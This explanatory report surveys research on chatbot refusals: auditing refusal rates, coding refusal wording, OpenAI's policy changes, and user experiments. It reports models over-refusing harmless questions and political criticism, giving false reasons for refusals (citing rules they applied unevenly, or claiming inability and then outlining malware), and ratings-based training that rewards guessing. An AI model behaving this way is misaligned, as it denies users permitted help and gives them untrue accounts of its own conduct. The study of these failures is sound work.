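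The method works only where the API reports probabilities, as did 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. A shift in the probabilities does not show that refusals changed, and the method can't identify the cause, which may be new hardware. It might also miss a change to a separate filter. It is most useful as a signal for an auditor to rerun the refusal tests immediately.

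### Planning a test

A small audit could build on the question about ibuprofen. An auditor writes 50 harmless questions about common medicines that a packet leaflet would answer, and 50 unrelated control questions, for example about cooking. Software sends each question 20 times per round, in random order. The auditor runs at least two rounds before any expected change to measure how much the results vary on their own.

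Every round uses the same wording, model version, system prompt, temperature, country and type of account. For each response, the auditor saves the full text, any error code, the model name the API reports and the UTC time. The auditor also decides in advance which comparison will count. If refusals rise for the medicine questions but not for the controls, the change is specific to the subject. If both rise, a general or technical cause is more likely. When an unexpected topic stands out, the auditor treats it as a lead and tests it with new runs, because results singled out for being unusual are more likely to be flukes.

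Even a clear result shows only that the service behaves differently. To connect the change to a new usage policy, the auditor needs other evidence, such as a company statement. Matching dates are weak evidence because some company, court or legislature does something newsworthy almost every week, so a change in refusals will usually fall close to one of these events by chance.

### What OpenAI allows outsiders to test

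OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" under the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, but it forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The October 2025 version already banned unsolicited testing. The policy does not define these terms, so auditors have to judge for themselves whether a test counts as evaluation or safety testing.

Asking a model to repeat a Wikipedia page or give the dose printed on a packet looks like evaluation, because the model should answer. Sending requests it should refuse, to see whether it does, is much closer to safety testing. Weidener and colleagues included 15 such requests and withheld their wording from the public. A study of over-refusal doesn't need them. When a model declines a harmless prompt, the auditor should record the refusal and leave the prompt unchanged. Rewording it until the model answers would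 spoil the comparison with earlier rounds, and OpenAI might regard it as circumvention.

OpenAI bans using its outputs to train competing models, and the ban covers outputs from evaluations, including those an auditor gives to someone else for that purpose. A public archive of responses should therefore include a notice of this restriction.

An auditor who misunderstands these rules could lose their account, which would leave a permanent gap in the record. Asking OpenAI for written approval before a long audit is sensible, although a company that knows about a test could treat the auditor's account differently. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect this kind of research because some social media companies have sued researchers and AI companies may do the same.

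## How refusal wording has changed, and whether its reasons can be believed

Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 largely stopped explaining its refusals. By 2026, the leading models usually explained why they refused, at least when the request was harmful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also almost stopped apologising. Measuring such changes requires a coding scheme, a fixed set of categories that people or software apply to every response.

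### A coding scheme for refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its scheme on linguists' research into how people turn each other down. Linguists regard a refusal as a threat to "face", the self-image people try to keep up in front of others. Someone who declines an invitation therefore tends to apologise, hedge or offer an excuse. The scheme uses three layers to record whether models do the same.

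The first layer is the action, meaning whether the response delivers all, part, or none of what the user asked for. Coders judge this by the content provided and ignore any statement that the model will or won't help, because a model may output a refusal and then answer anyway. They code the reason and the phrasing only if the response delivers none of what the user asked for.

The second layer is the main reason, which can be one of four:

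- **None:** the model declines without explaining.
- **Inability:** it lacks a tool, some knowledge or a body.
- **Policy:** its rules or programming forbid the request.
- **Ethics:** the request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong.

If a reply gives several reasons, coders take the one closest to the words of refusal. They ignore "As an AI", which explains nothing by itself.

For the third layer, phrasing, coders note whether the refusal is explicit or implied, then mark which of 11 features it contains, such as an apology, a hedge, sympathy or an offer of other help.

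Policy and ethical reasons for refusing often overlap, since companies base their rules partly on ethics. Li and colleagues separate them because they place responsibility differently. "My guidelines don't allow that" places responsibility on the company, while "that would hurt someone" places it on the user.

Suppose someone asks for a fake doctor's note to get a day off work, and a model replies: "I'm sorry, but I can't write a fake doctor's note. Forging a medical document is illegal. It would be better to ask your manager for a day off. Would you like help with that email?" A coder would record the following:

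| Layer | Code | Evidence in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Non-compliance | The user has no note |
| Reason | Ethics | "Forging a medical document is illegal" |
| Phrasing | Explicit | "I can't write" |
| Feature | Apology | "I'm sorry" |
| Feature | Negative stance on the request | "illegal" |
| Feature | Suggestion of a morally better course | "It would be better to ask" |
| Feature | Offer of other help | "Would you like help" |

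If the model had then written the email, the coder would also have marked an "executed alternative", meaning other help the model actually gave. If the second sentence had been "My guidelines don't let me write medical documents", the coder would have marked the reason as policy and would not have marked a negative stance.

The scheme has no single code for a safe completion. It codes an answer that gives the safe part of what the user asked for as partial compliance, but codes an answer that gives useful information about something safer as non-compliance with an executed alternative. Anyone using the scheme to track safe completions has to count both.

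### What the models wrote

Li and colleagues collected 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories, such as hate, privacy and specialised advice. They took 132 from SORRY-Bench, a set of test prompts, and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real chats. They sent every prompt through an API to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba, and got 3,200 responses. Four of the 16 were reasoning-mode versions of others on the list, so the test covered 12 distinct models.

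Two of the researchers independently coded 100 responses and agreed on every action and reason. GPT-5.5 then coded the whole set. It matched the final human labels on 95% of actions and 94% of reasons, but on only 81% of decisions about whether a reply suggested a morally better course, so the figures for such suggestions are less reliable than the rest.

The models complied at least partly with 21% of the requests. In another 2% of cases, a filter blocked the request before the user received any text. In 77%, the model wrote a reply that did not deliver what the user wanted. These 2,461 refusals gave the following reasons:

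| Reason | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| Policy | 6% |
| Inability | 1% |

Older models refused without giving a reason more often than newer ones, a difference the averages don't show. GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, all from 2024, wrote 390 of the 567 refusals that gave no reason. Most of GPT-4o's used the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Without these three models, the share of ethical reasons rises to 84% and the share with no reason falls to 9%.

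About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and GPT-5.5 found no hedges. Of the refusals, 55% offered other help and 39% gave some. But most of the models also described the request as wrong in more than half of their refusals. Even on suicide and self-harm, where the refusals were most sympathetic, the models described the request as wrong about 40% of the time. Li and colleagues contrast this with British clinical guidance, which calls for a non-judgemental attitude.

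Sympathy can also come across as an accusation. When asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. This counts as solidarity under the scheme, but Li and colleagues say the reply treats the request as a sign of illness and may provoke the user to argue.

### The disappearing apology

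The clearest change over time is in OpenAI's models. The percentages here are shares of each model's refusals.

| | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5.3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 94% | 40% | 4% |
| Gives no reason | 92% | 23% | 9% |
| Gives an ethical reason | 8% | 73% | 87% |
| Describes the request as wrong | 4% | 55% | 61% |
| Offers other help | 4% | 52% | 85% |
| Gives other help | 7% | 66% | 39% |

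Anthropic's models also came to apologise less when refusing. Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, apologised in more than 90% of its refusals, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 40%, and the 2026 models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in 0% and 1%. The two companies started from different styles, since Opus 3, unlike GPT-4o, already passed judgement freely on requests.

A change in which prompts the models refused can't explain the fall in apologies. GPT-4o refused 157 of the 200 prompts and GPT-5.3 refused 175, so both refused at least 132 of the same prompts. GPT-4o apologised in all but about ten of its refusals and GPT-5.3 in only about seven, so on most of the shared prompts GPT-4o apologised and GPT-5.3 did not.

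The trend does not hold across the whole industry. None of the Llama 3.1 models' refusals in this test contained an apology, although the models date from 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B dates from 2025, yet 61% of its refusals contained one. The absence of an apology therefore helps to date a refusal only if the reader knows which company's model produced it.

Li and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026 with 262 prompts, about half of them new, on the 13 models that were still available. The rates for each feature changed by 3.4 percentage points on average, so the results do not depend much on the choice of prompts or on a single run.

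The results depend on the kind of prompt. All the prompts were harmful, so we can learn little from the figures about how models word an over-refusal, where the user has done nothing wrong and an apology would make more sense. The researchers also used an API, without the system prompts that set the tone in ChatGPT or the Claude apps. Coders can identify a negative stance in the text, but the researchers didn't ask users how they felt about it, and it would take an experiment to show whether users feel judged.

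Part of the rise in negative stance also comes from giving reasons. A sentence like "forging a medical document is illegal" counts as both an ethical reason and a negative stance, so a model that starts explaining its refusals will tend to score higher on both. But a refusal can name a risk without condemning the request, and at least a quarter of GPT-5.3's refusals gave an ethical reason without a negative stance.

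### What OpenAI says it wants

Li and colleagues could not tell whether the companies meant to remove the apologies. OpenAI's guidelines and release notes give some idea of its intentions.

OpenAI presented the February 2025 revision of the Model Spec as a commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions". In that version, OpenAI (2025) preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level of authority, where a user's context can override them without an explicit request. One reason it gave was to "avoid being paternalistic".

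The change that bears most directly on refusals came on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list it last for that day, as "Updated refusal style to safe completion". OpenAI expected the new style to make responses near safety limits more helpful and more transparent. Its researchers had proposed the method in the paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The subtitle calls the training "output-centric" because it focuses more on whether the reply is safe than on whether the request looks dangerous.

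OpenAI described this as a change of style, but a safe completion also gives the user some help that a plain refusal does not. GPT-4o partly answered seven of the 200 harmful prompts, GPT-5 eight and GPT-5.3 nine, which is hardly a change. The share of refusals that gave substitute help rose steeply from GPT-4o to GPT-5, then fell from 66% to 39% with GPT-5.3, while the share that only offered help kept rising. GPT-5.3 was therefore more likely than GPT-5 to end a refusal with a question instead of providing help. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's claim of greater helpfulness, because a plainly harmful request may have no part that is safe to answer. Safe completion can help more in borderline cases, such as a question about which medicines are dangerous together.

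The date of a published guideline is also an unreliable sign of when a model changed. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before it added safe completion to the Model Spec. If the version Li and colleagues tested behaved like the one at launch, GPT-5 was using much of the new style before the public guidelines described it.

Later revisions dealt with particular users and situations:

| Date | Change to the Model Spec |
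|---|---|
| October 2025 | With users who show signs of delusion or mania, the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing harmful beliefs |
| December 2025 | With users aged 13 to 17, it should refuse some kinds of role-play, offer safer alternatives when there are credible risks and encourage the involvement of trusted adults |
| August 2026 | A new section has the title "Be clear about capabilities and limits" |

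OpenAI also changes its models' tone without revising the Model Spec. Between the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions, it announced five updates to its ChatGPT models' personality or response style. OpenAI promised that the 3 March update would bring fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, which could easily affect how a refusal reads. The notes for these updates do not mention refusals by name. Anyone who notices a change in ChatGPT's refusals in the spring of 2026 should therefore check the release notes before attributing it to a new guideline.

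*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether 16 models from six companies follow their developers' published guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's models did relatively well on avoiding judgemental refusals and worse on giving regulated advice. But the main scores used a company's own model as the judge, and a model may fail to detect a tone that it uses itself. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 described requests as wrong in 61% of its refusals. That looks less favourable, although they tested a later model on harsher prompts and used a broader definition.

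### How stock phrases in training lead to wrongful refusals

The wording of the refusals a model is trained on can also affect how often it refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small open-weight models on differently worded versions of example refusals. A typical example had a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. They moved the statement, removed it or removed the reason, and kept the rest as similar as they could.

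They trained each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Then they tested it on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", and on requests that really were harmful. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of each:

| Wording of the training examples | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
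| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the specific request | 80% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal raised the share of harmless questions that the model answered from 39% to 71%. It also slightly increased harmful answers on this test. On a second set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 2%, and on four collections of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the average rate was about the same with or without the stock refusal. The same change led Mistral 7B to answer 75% of the harmless questions instead of 49%, and 6% of the harmful requests instead of none.

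Two further experiments suggest why this happens. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!", which refuses nothing, the model still answered only 44% of the harmless questions. When they used 15 differently worded refusals instead of a single style, it answered 55%. Repeating the same wording therefore seems to cause much of the problem. The model learns to link alarming words with a fixed opening, and the rest of the refusal follows.

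The researchers also added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 36 of 50 harmless questions containing it, compared with 44 for the model trained on reasons alone. On questions containing the other words, its results were mostly close to those of models trained with a different trigger. For "kill", the difference was only three questions out of 50, so the result for any single word is weak evidence.

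Companies train much larger models on far more data and often use other methods, so the size of the effect in ChatGPT or Claude is unknown. But the experiments show that wording and behaviour can be causally linked, although an auditor has to measure them separately. A company that rewrites its training examples to sound warmer may also change which harmless questions its model refuses.

Phrase detectors would miss some of the refusals that this training produces. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on reasons alone began its refusal with "It is highly illegal and dangerous" and never wrote that it could not help.

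### Rules that the Oversight Board could not find

A refusal that gives a reason seems more open than one that gives none, provided the reason is true. The most extensive evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and one of the models tested was Meta's, but the Board states that Meta had no role in the research.

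In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it named four targets: a leader, the leader's office, an institution and the government as a whole.

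The Board used seven prompts. In two, it asked for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. In three, it asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government. In the other two, it asked for a justification of violence or for violent satire. The Board sent each combination five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, and received 13,524 usable responses. Software sorted these into refusals and answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal.

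| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justification or satire involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the requests for criticism showed a clear difference. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval is wide (2.8 to 27) but excludes equal odds. The results varied a good deal between models, but the totals are safer to use because the Board's figures for individual models are inconsistent. For example, the Board writes that Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write a critical flyer or limerick, but lists a 25% refusal rate for that model on Taiwan in a table.

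The models often cited a rule to explain these refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and in one reply it described its rule as covering "any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused 19 of 20 requests for flyers against the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and seven of 25 for flyers against the five leaders of permissive places. Four of those seven refusals concerned Taiwan's president.

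Gemini 3 Pro likewise refused to write three of five flyers against Xi Jinping, saying that it did not produce material attacking "specific world leaders". But it wrote every flyer against Trump, Charles and Erdoğan. The Oversight Board concluded that models had cited explicit rules that they applied unevenly and that, as far as it could tell, did not exist.

The uneven application is stronger evidence against the model's stated reason than the failure to find the rules. Companies don't publish everything they train their models to do, so an unpublished rule may exist. But a model that reliably writes flyers about Trump can't be following a rule against flyers about every political leader. Either the rule was different from the one stated in the refusal, or there was no rule and the model had learned to respond differently to different names.

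### What could explain the difference between countries

Some replies cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro refused a request for a flyer about the King of Thailand and wrote that it was unable to produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting the monarch. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where Thai law does not apply. The Board warned that models could apply one country's speech restrictions to people in another, and gave the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China.

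The flyer prompt, however, began "There is a protest in" followed by the name of the place, which suggested that people were about to hand out the flyer in China. Someone there could go to prison for it, so a refusal may reflect concern for the protesters rather than obedience to the censor. The same concern appears in the opinion results. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive governments. A prompt about a protest in Brisbane would help to separate the two explanations.

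Safety is a less convincing reason for refusing the limericks, since that prompt mentioned no protest. It also does not explain why the models refused unusually often to criticize Taiwan's leaders. Taiwan's speech laws are permissive, but its status is politically sensitive, so the models may have learned to avoid subjects that are contentious in their training data. The Board lists training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these as possible causes, and does not choose between them.

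The Board switched off the cloud companies' optional filters and used its own short system prompt, so neither those filters nor the apps' usual system prompts could have caused the difference. For the same reason, the results do not describe what people see in ChatGPT or the Claude apps. All the prompts were in English, and ten hand-picked places can't represent the world. These limits matter less for the finding that some models cited rules they did not follow, because it compares each model's behavior with its own statements.

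### How to check a stated reason

A model generates the reason for a refusal just as it generates the rest of its text. It has no log of the training examples that made it refuse, and its explanation may not match the actual cause. Sometimes the reason is plainly false. In one worked example from the coding manual by Li and colleagues, the open model Zephyr declined to write malware, saying it was "not capable of writing code", but then outlined the steps for creating it.

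A refusal can make claims about the request or about the system. "Forging a medical document is illegal" is a claim about the request, and the user can check it by looking up the law. It may be true even if it had nothing to do with the refusal. "My guidelines forbid this" is a claim about the system, which users usually can't inspect. The finding that 6% of refusals cited policy therefore shows how often models mentioned rules, not how often rules caused them to refuse.

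The best way to test a stated rule is to treat it as a prediction. If a model refuses a question on the grounds that it cannot discuss doses of any medicine, an auditor can ask about doses of ibuprofen, paracetamol and antihistamines, add a few questions outside the rule, and repeat each one. If the model answers the question about paracetamol, the rule is not in force as stated. If all the responses fit the rule, it accurately describes the model's behaviour, though the cause could be a system prompt, a filter or the model's training. The Board's comparison of leaders works this way, and AI Watchman used the same approach to find that GPT-4.1 called a page too long to repeat but repeated longer ones.

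The true reason for a refusal may also be confidential. In September 2025, OpenAI clarified the parts of the Model Spec about keeping developers' instructions private. Suppose the pharmacy chain that sends dose questions to a pharmacist also tells its assistant not to reveal its instructions. The assistant can still decline honestly by telling the customer that it can't discuss doses here. It would be lying if it said it was refusing because the information was dangerous, since the chain made the rule for business reasons.

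### Short refusals and explained refusals

"I can't help with that" has advantages for a company. It is easy to test and translate, doesn't accuse anyone, and gives little guidance to someone trying to get around a filter. Above all, it can't misstate a policy or a law, because it mentions neither.

But a short refusal also leaves an innocent user unsure whether to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or complain, and experiments generally find that people rate such replies worse. Kim and Kim's results also suggest that a stock refusal in the training data may teach the model to turn down more harmless questions.

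An explanation can solve these problems when it is specific and correct. A user who learns that the model has mistaken a question about a balloon for one about a bomb can correct the mistake. A wrong explanation does more harm than no explanation. The company may appear to have banned criticism of world leaders, or to enforce Thai law in Australia, and its support staff then have to answer for a rule that doesn't exist.

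A sensible compromise is for the model to state plainly what it won't do, give whatever safe help it can, and describe any risk in the request. It should mention a company policy only if the company has supplied the text. This would rule out much of what the Board found without returning to GPT-4o's single-sentence refusal.

The Oversight Board goes further. It wants companies to tell users clearly and specifically whenever a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and to name the restriction and the country. As a precedent, it cites Meta's practice since 2024 of telling users when it removes a post because of a government's request.

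Such notices are practical where a separate mechanism makes the decision. A filter can report which of its rules a request triggered, and a company that blocks a subject in one country knows about the block. But no component records when a tendency that the model picked up from its training data takes effect. If the company asked the model to write the notice, users would get another unreliable reason that looked more official. For these cases the company would have to run comparisons like the Board's before release and publish the results. The Board recommends part of this when it asks for safety evaluations and documentation that take account of restrictive speech laws.

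OpenAI made a narrower promise in its October 2025 Model Spec, committing to be open about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It intends to do this mainly through the Model Spec itself, and to disclose more when it adapts a model significantly, for instance because of local laws. A user could therefore find such a restriction in a public document and still see no mention of it in the refusal.

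## What experiments show about users' reactions to refusals

In experiments, people prefer almost any answer to a refusal, and better wording of the refusal only partly reduces that preference. Researchers have measured this by asking people to rate replies or choose between two models' replies. Both methods record reactions to single replies, so they are only indirect evidence of how people react when a product they use every day changes.

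### Which refusals people mind least

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, one on requests that a model could not fulfil for technical reasons and one on requests that a policy restricted. The studies compared four styles of refusal. The baseline was a brief refusal without a reason. A factual refusal explained the AI's limits, an opinionated one objected to the request, and a diverting one suggested something else. Participants found the baseline significantly more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style.

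*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared refusals with full answers as well as with each other. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated four full answers and four different kinds of refusal, giving 3,840 ratings in all. Each question came with a harmless or malicious role for the participant to play. For "How do vaccines work?", the participant was either a medical student or someone writing a speech full of false claims about vaccines.

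Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales. Full answers scored about 5.5 for satisfaction, and the table shows how far the ratings of the other replies differed from those of full answers.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal that offers something else | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
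| Refusal with an explanation | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Explaining a refusal recovered less than a quarter of the satisfaction users lost when they were refused directly, but more than half of the lost transparency. Offering an alternative was no better than explaining, except on helpfulness.

The vague partial answer did best, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it. However, they wrote these answers to seem cooperative while leaving out specifics, with no mention that anything was missing. Participants still rated them at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, so the transparency score measured participants' impressions, which were wrong in this case. A safe completion that states what it leaves out might score lower, because the user would know about the gap.

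The questions also looked harmless. One asked about the benefits of a balanced diet, so a refusal would have seemed absurd to anyone playing a nutritionist. People would probably mind a refusal less if the request were plainly dangerous.

Participants preferred full answers even in the malicious roles, although the researchers could not check how seriously anyone played a role. Zheng and colleagues also concluded that people in malicious roles reacted worse to refusals than people in harmless ones, but their statistical model cannot support this. It includes the role, the type of reply and whether the reply suited the role, and because the first two determine the third, their effects cannot be separated. Adding up the model's coefficients still gives the average rating in each situation. Contrary to the paper's conclusion, these averages show that people in harmless roles were about 0.7 points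 less satisfied with direct refusals than people in malicious ones. For vague partial answers there was almost no difference.

A company that picks the refusal style with the best average rating may still annoy many of its users, because an average can hide opposite tastes. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) showed refusals of ordinary requests, such as writing the start of a story, to 22 creative writers. The refusals ranged in tone from humorous and romantic to critical. The writers' reactions depended on the stage of their work, their beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to have.

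### Choosing between two replies

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type their own prompts, see replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a program to identify refusals in these comparisons and to separate ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as a lack of live data. The program classified 88% of a test set correctly.

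| Reply | Share of comparisons won | Share won when the other model answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |

Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons overall. Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after controlling for the models, reply length and the replies' similarity to the prompt.

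Pasch suggests that users take an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves. That is plausible, but ethical and technical refusals respond to different prompts, which may also affect users' reactions. When a model refuses to write a dark joke, the user can see that the other model wrote one. But a user who asks for today's gold price may accept that a model has no live data, and may distrust a rival that gives a price anyway. To isolate the effect of the reason, an experimenter would have to refuse the same request on different grounds.

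Users also seem to react less negatively when a refusal is justified. OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag 70% of the prompts that received ethical refusals. Refusals of those prompts won 7% of comparisons, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11%. Longer ethical refusals also won more often, by nine percentage points for each standard deviation of length, though this may be because they contained more help.

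Chatbot Arena users who see a refusal beside an answer know that the refusal was avoidable. People who use one chatbot at a time don't have that comparison, so the 4% probably exaggerates how badly they would react. Refusals may also affect what people choose to ask, so Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modeled users' decisions to send risky prompts as well as their choices between replies. Their paper, *User preferences for large language model refusals*, uses data from the same website, now called LMArena.

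### Correct answers, wrong answers and refusals

Sometimes the alternative to a refusal is a wrong answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared correct answers, wrong answers and refusals in a single session. Each of the 599 participants, all in the United States, saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers prepared the replies in advance using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked which were correct.

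The researchers assigned each participant to one of five conditions. An unexplained refusal was the single sentence "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question". An explained refusal added that the AI had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Condition | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Average satisfaction with refusals |
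|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Rare, unexplained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Rare, explained | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, unexplained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, explained | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

Nahar and colleagues found that, without explanations, people disliked rare and frequent refusals equally. An explanation raised satisfaction with rare refusals by 0.68 points and with frequent refusals by 0.18 points, though the second increase was not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was significant (p = 0.001). Explanations may have helped less with frequent refusals because the same two were repeated and became less convincing.

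Even the best refusals scored below 2 out of 5. Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.38 with no refusals and 3.21 with rare, explained ones. Replacing two replies rated 3.38 with two rated 1.91 would lower the average by 0.16, which is about the size of the reported drop. The refusals therefore did not noticeably lower people's satisfaction with the other answers.

In every condition that included refusals, participants preferred wrong answers to refusals. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points out of 5. Judging by the published averages, the wrong answers scored about 3.1 for accuracy, slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants doubted these answers but did not know they were wrong, so the results are not evidence that people like answers they know to be false. The questions were also not the participants' own, so a mistake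 had no consequences for them.

Participants did not judge a system's answers to be more accurate when it refused some questions. Nahar and colleagues had thought they might, because a source that admits ignorance can seem more careful. The participants were right, because the researchers had replaced equal numbers of correct and wrong answers with refusals, which left half of the remaining answers wrong in every condition.

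A system that can detect its likely errors would refuse mainly the questions it would otherwise get wrong. If all four refusals in the frequent-refusal condition had replaced wrong answers, participants would have seen nine correct answers and five wrong ones, and they might have noticed that accuracy had risen from 50% to 64%. The experiment shows that refusals alone do not make a system more credible, but it did not test whether users would find a system more credible if it refused mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

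### Training models on user ratings

Companies that train models on people's preferences often use a reward model, a program that learns to predict which replies people will like and scores the model's replies during training. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on immediate satisfaction could teach a model to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

Their figures show how strong this incentive could be. The averages imply satisfaction scores of about 3.75 for a correct answer and 3.0 for a wrong one, compared with 1.91 for the best-rated kind of refusal. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly. A guess then earns an average of

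3.75*p* + 3.0(1 − *p*).

This is at least 3.0 for any value of *p*, so a model trained only to maximise these ratings would guess even if its answer were certain to be wrong. To make it refuse whenever it had less than a 50% chance of being right, the company would have to deduct about 2.9 points for each wrong answer. Users can't make that deduction because they often don't know which answers are wrong, so the company has to check answers against reliable sources and score accuracy separately.

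A similar problem arises with refusals based on policy. If an ethical refusal beats a normal answer only 4% of the time, a reward model trained on such choices will favour compliance, including with some requests that an AI model should refuse. *WildReward* (2026) presents a reward model built from real users' feedback, with a partial remedy for this problem. Another AI model checks each refusal and labels it as correct if the request was harmful.

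Under its instructions, the checker labels any explicit refusal of a safe request as a false refusal. This protects justified safety refusals, but not honest admissions of ignorance. A model that declined a harmless history question because it lacked the facts would get the same label as one that mistook the question for a threat. Companies therefore need at least three labels: justified by safety, justified by lack of knowledge, and unjustified.

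Reward models' scores do not always match users' preferences. Zheng and colleagues tested five public reward models and used GPT-4o as a sixth judge. Several gave direct refusals their highest score when the user's purpose was malicious, and the vague partial answers that participants preferred often came last among the refusals. Simply copying the participants' preferences would be a mistake, because they also preferred full answers when playing someone with malicious aims. User ratings are good evidence of which wording people find least annoying, but a company needs other evidence to decide what its model should refuse.

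### Why satisfaction is not trust

Users' satisfaction with a reply can differ from their trust in the system. Satisfaction is a judgement of how well the reply met their wishes, while trust is a willingness to rely on the system when something is at stake and they can't easily check the result. A customer who asks how much ibuprofen to take may be annoyed by an assistant that sends them to a pharmacist, but still trust it more the next time it does answer. Someone who receives a vague partial answer may be satisfied until they discover what it left out.

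More trust in a system is better only when the system is right. An experiment that only has participants rate how much they trust an assistant can't distinguish well-placed trust from gullibility.

Nahar and colleagues came closest to measuring trust. At the end of the session, participants rated the system on 13 items, including "trustworthy", "believable" and "reliable", but also "likable" and "friendly". Participants tended to rate all 13 items similarly, so the researchers averaged them into a single score, which did not differ significantly between the five conditions. People can evidently dislike individual refusals without thinking less of the system overall.

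This result is reassuring for companies, but it is weak evidence about trust because the score mixes trust with liking and the experiment could have missed a small effect. With 121 people in the group that saw no refusals and 478 in the others, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 points on the five-point scale.

Nahar and colleagues also found that reactions varied with participants' need for cognitive closure, which is how strongly someone prefers definite answers to uncertainty. Those with a high need rated the system without refusals 0.41 points above the systems that refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so a model that guessed instead of refusing would most easily mislead the people who most disliked refusals.

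### How far the results carry

The finding that explanations help only when refusals are rare may not apply to policy refusals, because all the refusals in this experiment concerned missing knowledge. An explanation like "I found conflicting information" describes the evidence, while "my guidelines don't allow that" cites a rule the user may resent. Zheng and colleagues tested refusals of a sensitive kind, but each participant saw each style only once, so their results provide little evidence about the effects of repetition.

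The sessions were also short. Participants typically finished the Nahar experiment in less than 17 minutes, and they could not rephrase a question or ask why the AI had refused. People who turn to a chatbot for emotional support may return to it for months and reveal more each time. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) therefore treats refusals in mental health support as part of a developing interaction.

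Most importantly for anyone tracking revisions, no condition changed the style or frequency of refusals partway through, so participants who saw frequent refusals had never seen the same system refuse rarely. The replies appeared in random order, so the researchers could not examine how one refusal affected the rating of the next answer.

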